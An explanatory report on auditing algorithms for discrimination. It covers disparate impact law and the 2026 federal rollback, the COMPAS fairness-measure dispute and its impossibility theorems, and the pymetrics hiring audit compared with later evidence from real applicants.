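The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. White firefighters sued, and the city lost because it had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the exam. The case shows that employers do face pressure to avoid unequal group outcomes, but also that the law already limits how they may respond.

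The office does not conclude that disparate impact must disappear. It would keep the doctrine as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly, and it proposes three limits on claims:

1. **Business necessity becomes a low bar.** An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
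2. **The worker must prove causation from the start.** A complaint has to identify the particular practice and give facts showing that it caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
3. **The worker must produce an alternative that is just as good.** It has to reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the claim fails.

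These limits would change the outcome of many claims about software. The employer in this report's first worked example, whose screen had an impact ratio of 0.76, would currently have to prove that the screen was job-related. Under the first limit, the employer could call the software an aptitude test and leave the applicant to show that it was irrational. The third limit would be even harder for an applicant to meet. In lending, Upstart and its monitor could not agree on whether a small loss of accuracy mattered, even though the monitor had full access to the company's data. A rejected job applicant would have to settle that question beyond reasonable debate, usually without seeing the model.

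The first limit also fits awkwardly with *Griggs*. The office presumes that a high school diploma requirement is job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in that case. The office answers that Duke Power probably did intend to discriminate, because it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is plausible as history, but the trial court had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway.

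### Replies to the opinion

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so the doctrine no longer depends only on how judges read the 1964 law. The Act requires employers to "demonstrate" business necessity, and it defines "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuasion. Congress did this to overturn part of *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a 1989 decision that had left that burden on workers. Presuming that most tests are job-related would shift much of the burden back to workers.

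The third limit has a similar problem. The 1991 Act tells courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* ruling. The office cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective on cost, though that ruling quoted an opinion from the year before, which four of the justices had joined.

The office replies that the Constitution outranks the statute, so judges should choose a narrower reading of Title VII if the ordinary one would force employers to discriminate. This argument depends heavily on how strong the pressure on employers is, and the opinion contains no data on how often they adjust their hiring to avoid disparate impact suits. It relies on court cases, legal scholarship and reasoning about employers' incentives.

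The opinion has limited legal force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Workers can still bring their own cases, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, and state laws still apply. The office also did not address age discrimination, which matters for the lawsuit against the hiring software company Workday. Judges do not have to defer to the Justice Department's reading, because the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright* (2024) to decide for themselves what statutes mean. The office itself cites that ruling as a reason to reject the EEOC's reading.

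Former leaders of federal agencies have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops checking its hiring tests because the EEOC no longer treats them as a priority could still lose a lawsuit brought by a private plaintiff.

Some state attorneys general have continued to bring disparate impact cases despite the federal position. In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, a variable similar to those that had caused problems for Upstart. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

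The Supreme Court may still adopt the office's view. In 2015 it upheld disparate impact claims in housing but warned that, without safeguards, they might lead to racial quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it narrowed a part of the Voting Rights Act that had also focused on results, allowing liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office borrowed its approach from that decision. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in *Ricci* that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later, but a majority of the Court has not yet resolved that conflict.

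### What the EEOC has withdrawn

The EEOC has moved much faster than the courts. By early December 2026 it had dropped most of the guidance for employers on avoiding disparate impact, along with its main source of data on the makeup of their workforces.

| What the EEOC withdrew | Status |
|---|---|
| Guidance on voluntary affirmative action | Rescinded 30 June 2026 |
| Guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records | Revoked 29 October 2026 |
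| Guidelines on evaluating hiring and promotion practices | Sent to the White House in October 2026; rescission reported 8 December |
| Annual reports of employees' race and sex | Proposal 21 July 2026; final vote 8 December |

The guidelines on hiring and promotion matter most for bias audits. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the EEOC has since rescinded guidelines that were nearly 50 years old.

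That description fits the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Office of Legal Counsel had attacked by name in June. So the EEOC has almost certainly withdrawn the Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and are the basis for most American hiring audits. But it had adopted them jointly with the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission, and its vote doesn't remove them from other agencies' rules.

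The rule can stay in use after the document is no longer in force. Courts were always free to use other tests, and an auditor can still divide one selection rate by another.

The annual reports, known as EEO-1 forms, began in 1966. Private employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, had to count their staff by race, ethnicity and sex in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC ended the requirement in a two-to-one vote.

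Lucas argues that employers who expect disparities to attract investigators have a reason to "manage those numbers". In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), she says that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, companies published their figures, set diversity targets and began making decisions by race and sex. Some paid managers to meet the targets. If she is right about those companies, they probably broke the law, but that doesn't show that the reporting forms caused them to. The reporting requirement was more than 50 years old by then, and she herself dates the change to after a public outcry.

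Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the change. She cited the EEOC's case against Allied Services, a waste company accused of routinely rejecting qualified women as truck drivers, which was settled in April 2026. The company's forms showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. Lucas replies that the EEOC can still demand such data when it investigates a particular employer. She has done so in investigations of Nike and Harvard, which are accused of discriminating against white men and others through their diversity programmes.

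### What auditors lose

The end of the EEO-1 forms has a limited effect on auditors of hiring software, because the forms counted employees but not applicants and so couldn't be used to calculate a selection rate. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the forms helped the agency quickly identify which employers to focus on. Without them, the agency will depend more on complaints from applicants, who rarely know how others fared.

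WGAU reports that large companies will probably keep collecting some data, partly because the Civil Rights Act requires them to preserve records that might matter in a discrimination investigation. California and Illinois also require similar annual reports.

The loss of the Uniform Guidelines is more serious. Under them, employers were supposed to keep records of how their selection procedures affected applicants of each race and sex, which auditors need. These records were already incomplete, as the missing data on pymetrics applicants showed. An employer that no longer expects the EEOC to ask for them has less reason to collect them.

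Under the Guidelines, employers were also expected to check whether a test with an adverse impact predicted good work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for just one kind of study, and argues that typical employers find them incomprehensible. A small firm could hardly do such a study without a consultant, so there was a good case for simplifying the rules. But withdrawing them leaves employers under much less federal pressure to find out whether their hiring software works.

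Auditors also lose a shared threshold. The four-fifths rule is crude, but vendors and their clients did not choose it. If each company sets its own standard, it can more easily choose one that its system will pass, and a passing result will be harder to interpret.

The June opinion may also discourage companies from acting on what an audit finds. The Office of Legal Counsel writes that even race-neutral changes count as intentional discrimination if an employer makes them "for the purpose of altering racial balance". If a vendor has two equally accurate models and picks the one that rejects fewer Black applicants, a rejected white applicant could cite that choice as evidence of discrimination. Yet under the office's third limit, a court can infer discrimination against Black applicants when an employer refuses an equally good model with a smaller disparity. The office doesn't explain how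 an employer could safely choose between the two models. A cautious company might decide not to build the second model, or not to measure the disparity at all.

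## Which measure of fairness should an audit use?

An auditor with good records and a cooperative client still has to decide what to compare. People argued over this choice before the software existed. As Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair school or employment test, then showed that they could not all hold at once. The argument revived in 2016 over COMPAS, when a journalistic investigation and the tool's maker used the same data to reach opposite conclusions about whether it was fair.

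### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, but Northpointe later said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. ProPublica also reported that Northpointe kept the calculations secret. Without the formula, reporters could only compare scores with what happened afterwards.

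*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations. To calculate error rates, they used the 7,214 people with enough follow-up and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

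| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Some critics objected to treating a medium score as a flag, but counting only high scores widened the gap, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

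Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. The company relied on the last row of the table, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. PPV was similar for Black and white defendants, so a judge could interpret a flag in much the same way for either group. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated.

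The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how the reporters had built their two-year data, which many later studies reused. The conflict between the two measures follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on those percentages.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the measures in a single equation. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will be arrested again. This share is the group's base rate. The tool correctly flags

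TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also wrongly flags

FP = (1 − p)N × FPR

of the others, where FPR is the false positive rate. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false flags must also equal TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for FP equal and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups:

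| Per 1,000 people | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Will not be arrested again | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has more false flags, and these are spread over fewer people.

An auditor who insists on equal false positive rates has to compromise on another measure. To lower group A's rate to 29% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 57% of the people in that group who will be arrested again, up from 35%. For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimates that the same change would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

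The auditor could instead equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. If the false positive rate were 36% and the false negative rate 35% in both groups, 64% of flagged people in group A would be arrested again, compared with 55% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously when the person is from group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, the average score among people who will reoffend should be the same in both groups, and the average score among people who won't reoffend should also be the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

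The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who will reoffend and y the average score of those who won't, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p_A = p_A x + (1 − p_A) y and p_B = p_B x + (1 − p_B) y.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(x − y). If the base rates differ, x − y must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who will reoffend must score 1 and everyone else 0.

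Replacing software with judges doesn't help. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including human judgement.

Testing more measures doesn't solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that when two groups' data differ, a model that passes any finite list of group comparisons will fail some other comparison. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate that calls a system "fair". But there may be no reason to care about the comparison the model fails, so the result doesn't show that every system is unjust.

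### Choosing the measure by the harm

One response is to pick the measure that tracks the most serious harm. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between two groups is then

extra penalty × (FPR of group A − FPR of group B).

If a flag added ten months in jail, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.2 months more on average than white defendants who don't reoffend, because COMPAS wrongly flags them more often. The gap also exists among people without long records. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants had 1.7 times the odds of a flag that white defendants had, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

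When an algorithm flags people for help, missing someone who needs it is a worse mistake than flagging someone who doesn't. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a school that predicts which students will fail so that it can offer them tutoring. An auditor there would look first at false negatives, the failing students whom the school didn't flag.

The theorem still applies to this approach, which only determines which inequality to accept. The approach also works less well when the two kinds of error harm different people, as they do in bail decisions. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false flag. A court that wanted to minimise total harm would flag everyone above a 28% risk at the lower figure, and everyone above about 6% at the higher one. Most of the disagreement over whom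 to flag could therefore come from how people weigh the two errors, even before anyone compares groups.

Statisticians such as Corbett-Davies and Goel would reject equal error rates as a target even when false positives do the most harm. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors take a middle view. They treat a gap in error rates only as a sign that the whole decision process may be discriminatory, never as a constraint for developers to satisfy. This is probably the most useful way for an auditor to treat the COMPAS figures, because the gap is large enough that it needs explaining, and the right remedy depends on the explanation.

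### Accepting near-equality

The theorem rules out exact equality, which few practitioners demand. When Bell and colleagues allowed the groups to differ by up to five percentage points on each measure, they found many workable combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

In the earlier example, allowing small gaps in PPV and the false negative rate greatly narrows the gap in false positive rates. If PPV is 62.5% in group A and 57.5% in group B, and the false negative rates are 37.5% and 32.5%, the equation gives false positive rates of 37.5% and 33.3%. No gap is larger than five points, whereas making PPV and the false negative rate exactly equal left a 14-point gap in false positive rates. The base rates in Broward County differed by 12 points, so a tool could in principle achieve similarly small gaps there,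 but COMPAS's error rates differed by about 20 points.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three tolerances. The results varied with the base rates:

| Prediction and groups | Base rates | Share of people a fair selection could include |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, women and men | 44% and 49% | Any share tested |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
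| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |

Because this search used the actual outcomes to choose the people, it shows that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them without knowing the outcomes. The datasets did not include COMPAS. In the worked example, a court would probably need a higher threshold for group A to reach the near-equal rates, which brings back the legal problem of treating people differently by race. Near-equality is usually harder to reach between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, because their base rates tend to differ more.

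Near-equality avoids the exact theorem, but only within limits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the groups' base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and allowing a five-point gap in false positive rates means accepting 50 extra false flags for every 1,000 people in the worse-off group who would not reoffend.

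Better prediction leaves less unfairness to distribute. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for scores that are calibrated across the whole population,

weighted score gaps + weighted calibration gaps = mean squared error × d.

The score gaps compare people in different groups who have the same outcome, and the calibration gaps compare people in different groups who have the same score. The last term, d, is a group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of those who don't. A developer who adjusts a model without changing its accuracy can only move unfairness from one term on the left to another. If the adjustment makes the model less accurate, the total grows.

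This is a strong argument for looking for better data before adjusting thresholds. COMPAS had plenty of room for improvement. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly only about 64% of the time. But the total doesn't measure harm. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, and the weights depend on how many people from each group share a score or an outcome, not on what the errors do to them.

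Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who calibrate the scores but equalise error rates only in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. This can satisfy both demands. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, however, so PPV must differ between groups. Jung and colleagues assume that people change their behaviour in response to the rule. If the available evidence about behaviour is equally informative for every group, the rule that minimises crime also equalises error rates. This condition is hard to meet in a city where police watch some neighbourhoods much more closely than others.

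### Changing the decision instead of the measure

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that all these approaches start too late. He calls them "formal" because they examine a single decision and take everything around it as given. He would instead examine why the groups differ and what the decision does to people who score badly, an approach he calls "substantive."

He illustrates the problem with a hypothetical risk tool that makes no errors. Such a tool would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, but at the base rates in the Broward data, it would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones. If the court jailed everyone the tool flagged, it would punish Black communities for conditions that past and present discrimination helped create.

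Green proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response reduces the inequality that produces different base rates. For pretrial justice, he suggests better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which studies have linked to lower crime, and an end to criminal penalties that governments introduced to subjugate minorities. The structural response makes a bad score less damaging. Courts could detain fewer people, offer high-risk defendants support, or limit the harm that detention does to later employment.

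A developer making an ordinary fairness fix tries to shrink the gap in false positive rates in Chouldechova's penalty formula, while Green's structural response would also shrink the penalty. If a flag added one month in jail instead of ten, the average racial difference in added jail time among people who don't reoffend would fall from 2.2 months to about a week, without any change to the model.

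The relational response could escape the theorem, because equal base rates are one of its two exceptions. But equalizing base rates could take generations, and judges have to rule on defendants now. The theorem still applies under the structural response, but it matters less. With both responses, Green deliberately changes the question from how to rank defendants to how the state should treat them.

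Some evidence suggests that courts could safely detain fewer people. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending. He also cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but led to more later, with no net effect. This evidence is weaker for defendants accused of serious violence, for whom the choice of measure matters most.

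Green concedes that his method provides questions and principles, not a precise plan, and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Opponents may also block the reforms. An auditor could still use his approach by reporting what happens to people after they are flagged, as well as how often the flags are wrong.

### Arrest is a poor record of crime

All the COMPAS figures above treat a new arrest as a new crime. But many offenders avoid arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some of the supposed false positives in Broward County probably did reoffend without being arrested.

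This matters most if the chance of arrest differs between groups. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in each reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and 200 of the 500 others. Police arrest 60% of reoffenders in group A and 40% in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Base rate in arrest records | 30% | 20% |
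| True PPV | 60% | 60% |
| PPV in arrest records | 36% | 24% |
| True false positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate in arrest records | 46% | 48% |

The tool treats the groups identically, but an auditor using arrest records would conclude that it exaggerates the risk of group B. If a developer corrected this apparent fault by lowering group B's scores, the more heavily policed group would have higher scores for the same conduct.

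Positive predictive value and calibration depend on the same arrest records as error rates, so switching between these measures doesn't avoid problems with those records. Selection rates don't use later arrests, but a tool trained to predict arrest still has the wrong target, like the health-risk algorithm that predicted patients' costs.

Biased policing may not explain the entire difference in base rates. Green, a strong critic of risk scores, argues that oppression has produced a real racial gap in offending, beyond any difference in patterns of arrest. Arrest data alone can't show how much of the 12-point gap in Broward reflects policing.

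### What evidence can settle

Researchers could compare arrests with surveys of victims, or with offences that come to light regardless of where police patrol. If the gap in base rates between groups is smaller in those sources, auditors should distrust every measure based on arrests. Researchers could also follow people after a decision to find out how much wrongful detention damages their work and housing and adds to their later convictions, and how much crime detention would have prevented. Developers can test whether better data would narrow the gap in error rates before anyone debates which group should bear more of the errors.

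Such evidence might settle the choice for the school that offers tutoring, where an unnecessary offer does little harm and a missed student may fail the year. It would narrow the disagreement over bail but not end it. People who accept every number in the Broward table can still differ over how many wrongly jailed defendants are worth one prevented assault, or whether a court may jail anyone for a crime they haven't committed. Stevenson and Mayson's survey measured how the public weighs these harms, but a majority's view doesn't settle what the state owes the people it jails.

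An auditor can at least keep these judgements visible by stating the main measure, the reason for choosing it and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results, and then publishing the results for the other measures too. If Northpointe and ProPublica had both followed this rule, they would still have disagreed about COMPAS, but the public would have known from the start that the dispute was about which mistakes matter.

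## Do audits find the discrimination that occurs?

Even when everyone agrees on a measure, an auditor can apply it to the wrong people or at the wrong stage of a decision. The clearest evidence comes from pymetrics, a hiring software company that tested its models for bias before release. Two research teams examined it using the four-fifths rule. In 2020, one checked the company's process and passed it. In 2026, the other published an analysis of the software's actual recommendations, which showed adverse impact against Black or Asian applicants in dozens of jobs.

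The later results are a reasonable test of how useful the audit was, because pymetrics had promised to prevent adverse impact and the auditors had checked its method for doing so. However, adverse impact doesn't prove unlawful discrimination.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for what Wilson and colleagues call a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders inspect a company's code with its permission. The auditors found the code sound and could not trick it, and they considered the company's staff checklist and second review reasonable safeguards against human error.

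The auditors also asked whether the way pymetrics prepared its data undermined the tests. Most of their statistical work dealt with missing data. Some players skipped games, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some racial groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent some people. When they filled the gaps in other ways and retested one of the company's models, it still passed the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile.

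pymetrics funded the audit, and Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract, the budget and a promise he had signed not to work for the company's competitors. The auditors had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent only people with other income could follow. They also agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it in public.

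The auditors concluded that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to a long list of limits. Two of those limits mattered a great deal. The auditors received working files from seven completed client projects but full data for only one, and they judged models on pymetrics' reference group of volunteers, not on the people who applied for each job.

pymetrics said that it later rechecked its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues called this a reasonable safeguard in case the reference group didn't resemble the applicants. But they had left the rechecking process out of the audit, so they had only the company's word that it worked.

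### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at applicants the software had not recommended.

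They then tested each position separately for adverse impact, using both the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance.

| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
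| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

About one in ten of the positions tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even though the pooled figures show no sign of a problem. These positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful racial group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

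These counts are fairly conservative. Hundreds of significance tests will produce some positive results by chance, so the researchers used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues think the higher figure may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator may look at one employer at a time.

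Women as a whole fared much better, with only 0.56% of their applications going to positions with adverse impact against women. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with the most successful combination of race and sex. The 2020 auditors had agreed not to test combined groups, partly because the EEOC did not treat them as protected categories.

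### How pooling hides a disparity

Before this study, researchers at pymetrics had published combined results for all the company's clients and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny. To reproduce the arithmetic, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs and another 1,000 from each apply for finance jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
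| Warehouse jobs | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance jobs | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled result shows perfect parity. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, gave a similar example in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) and said it was roughly the pattern they had found.

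The published numbers show only four positions with adverse impact against white applicants. There should have been more if many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants. It is more likely that pooling hid a minority of very unequal positions among many fairly equal ones. Suppose a quarter of a group's applications go to jobs that select 36% of its members and 60% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.6. The rest go to jobs that select 60% of everyone. The group's pooled selection rate is then 54%, and its pooled ratio is 0.9, the same as in pymetrics' records for Black applicants.

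Pooling can also show a disparity that neither job has on its own. For example, one job might have a selection rate of 60% for every group and another a rate of 30%. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 54% for A and 36% for B. The ratio is 0.67, even though neither job's rate differs by group.

US guidelines called for assessing one job at a time, as did pymetrics' own manual. The auditors' full report, by Wilson and colleagues, quotes instructions to test each position and location separately. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to follow this rule. They note that official guidance on New York City's hiring software law appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

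Testing each position separately leaves fewer people in each test. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test how Black applicants fared. An auditor can partly get around this by comparing groups within each job and then averaging the results. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged across positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell from 0.90 to 0.84. That is still above the threshold, so an average doesn't replace a list of the worst positions.

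### Why the audit and the later study disagree

Pooling explains why the company's published figures looked fair, but not why pymetrics passed the audit, because the auditors did not pool positions. Pymetrics most likely passed because a model can treat a balanced reference group of volunteers fairly and still reject a large share of Black applicants for a particular job. The applicants may differ from the volunteers in age, education or country, any of which may affect how they play the games.

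Other explanations are possible. Some clients asked pymetrics to customise its tests, and the auditors made no claims about customised models. Some employers used different cutoffs from the one in the later study. pymetrics may also have replaced some of the 82 models after its own rechecks, but only after those models had screened enough people to reveal the disparity.

The researchers don't yet know why the scores differed by race (Stanford University, 2026), and neither of two possible explanations has been tested. Bana guesses that some habits of play act as stand-ins for race. One game has players inflate balloons to show how much risk they will take, and Bana pointed out that someone at the poverty line sees risk differently. The models also learned from each employer's existing staff, who may not have been diverse.

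### People rejected everywhere

An employer that audits its own hiring can't tell whether other employers reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identity across all its clients. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics' software rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten.

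Some people would be rejected from every position they applied to even if each decision were independent. To estimate how many, the researchers kept each position's rejection rate the same but assumed a different, randomly chosen applicant at each one. The software rejected about 42% of applications on average, so with independent decisions, roughly 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them. The observed share of people rejected everywhere was higher than the researchers' baseline for every number of applications they examined.

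Bommasani and colleagues then made the same comparison with data from Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the share of applicants rejected everywhere almost exactly matched the share that independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of having one vendor assess everyone.

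This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of ability, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, whereas real applicants vary. A real applicant with poor skills could be rejected by four companies that have never shared any software. The fictitious applicants also sought entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics applicants sought jobs at many levels around the world, a difference the researchers acknowledge. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to follow real people through companies that use different screening methods.

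Still, the shared vendor probably contributed. pymetrics let people play its games only once every 330 days and reused the results for later applications, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances for most of a year. At least 42 models served more than one employer, and the very few people who applied to two employers using the same model received the same score twice.

The problem was also limited because about 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position. When the company ran a random sample of 939 people through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each person. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected to their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

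### How far the results can be trusted

Data on race was missing for about 60% of applicants, which left many positions with too little data to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact. They probably did undercount the positions where it occurred, but it is less certain that they underestimated the size of the gaps, because applicants who state their race may do better or worse than those who don't.

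The records end in 2022 and cover one company's games, so they provide little evidence about software that reads résumés or the language models that employers have adopted since. Many of the jobs were also outside the United States, and only about 35% of the applicants who gave a country lived there, so American discrimination law would not have applied to many of the decisions.

A larger gap is that nobody measured whether the scores predicted good work. Without that evidence, the study can't show which rejections were mistakes, whether an employer could have justified the disparity, or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative.

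These are reasons not to generalise from the exact percentages, but the audit still failed at its purpose. It was meant to establish whether the company's process produced models that met the four-fifths rule, and in dozens of positions the real recommendations did not meet it.

### The four-fifths rule is not the law

A test can also mislead when people misunderstand what it measures. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that an impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to statistical significance, and they must also decide whom to compare. If a fire service in Brooklyn employs few women, a court might compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population. Software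 that calculates a ratio from whatever data it receives does not check whether the comparison population is appropriate.

Watkins and colleagues also found an error in the version of the rule that spread through fairness research and into popular software toolkits. The original rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but the research version compares a minority with the majority. Suppose an employer with mostly white applicants selects 70% of Asian applicants, 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.71 under the original rule, which fails, but 0.83 under the research version, which passes.

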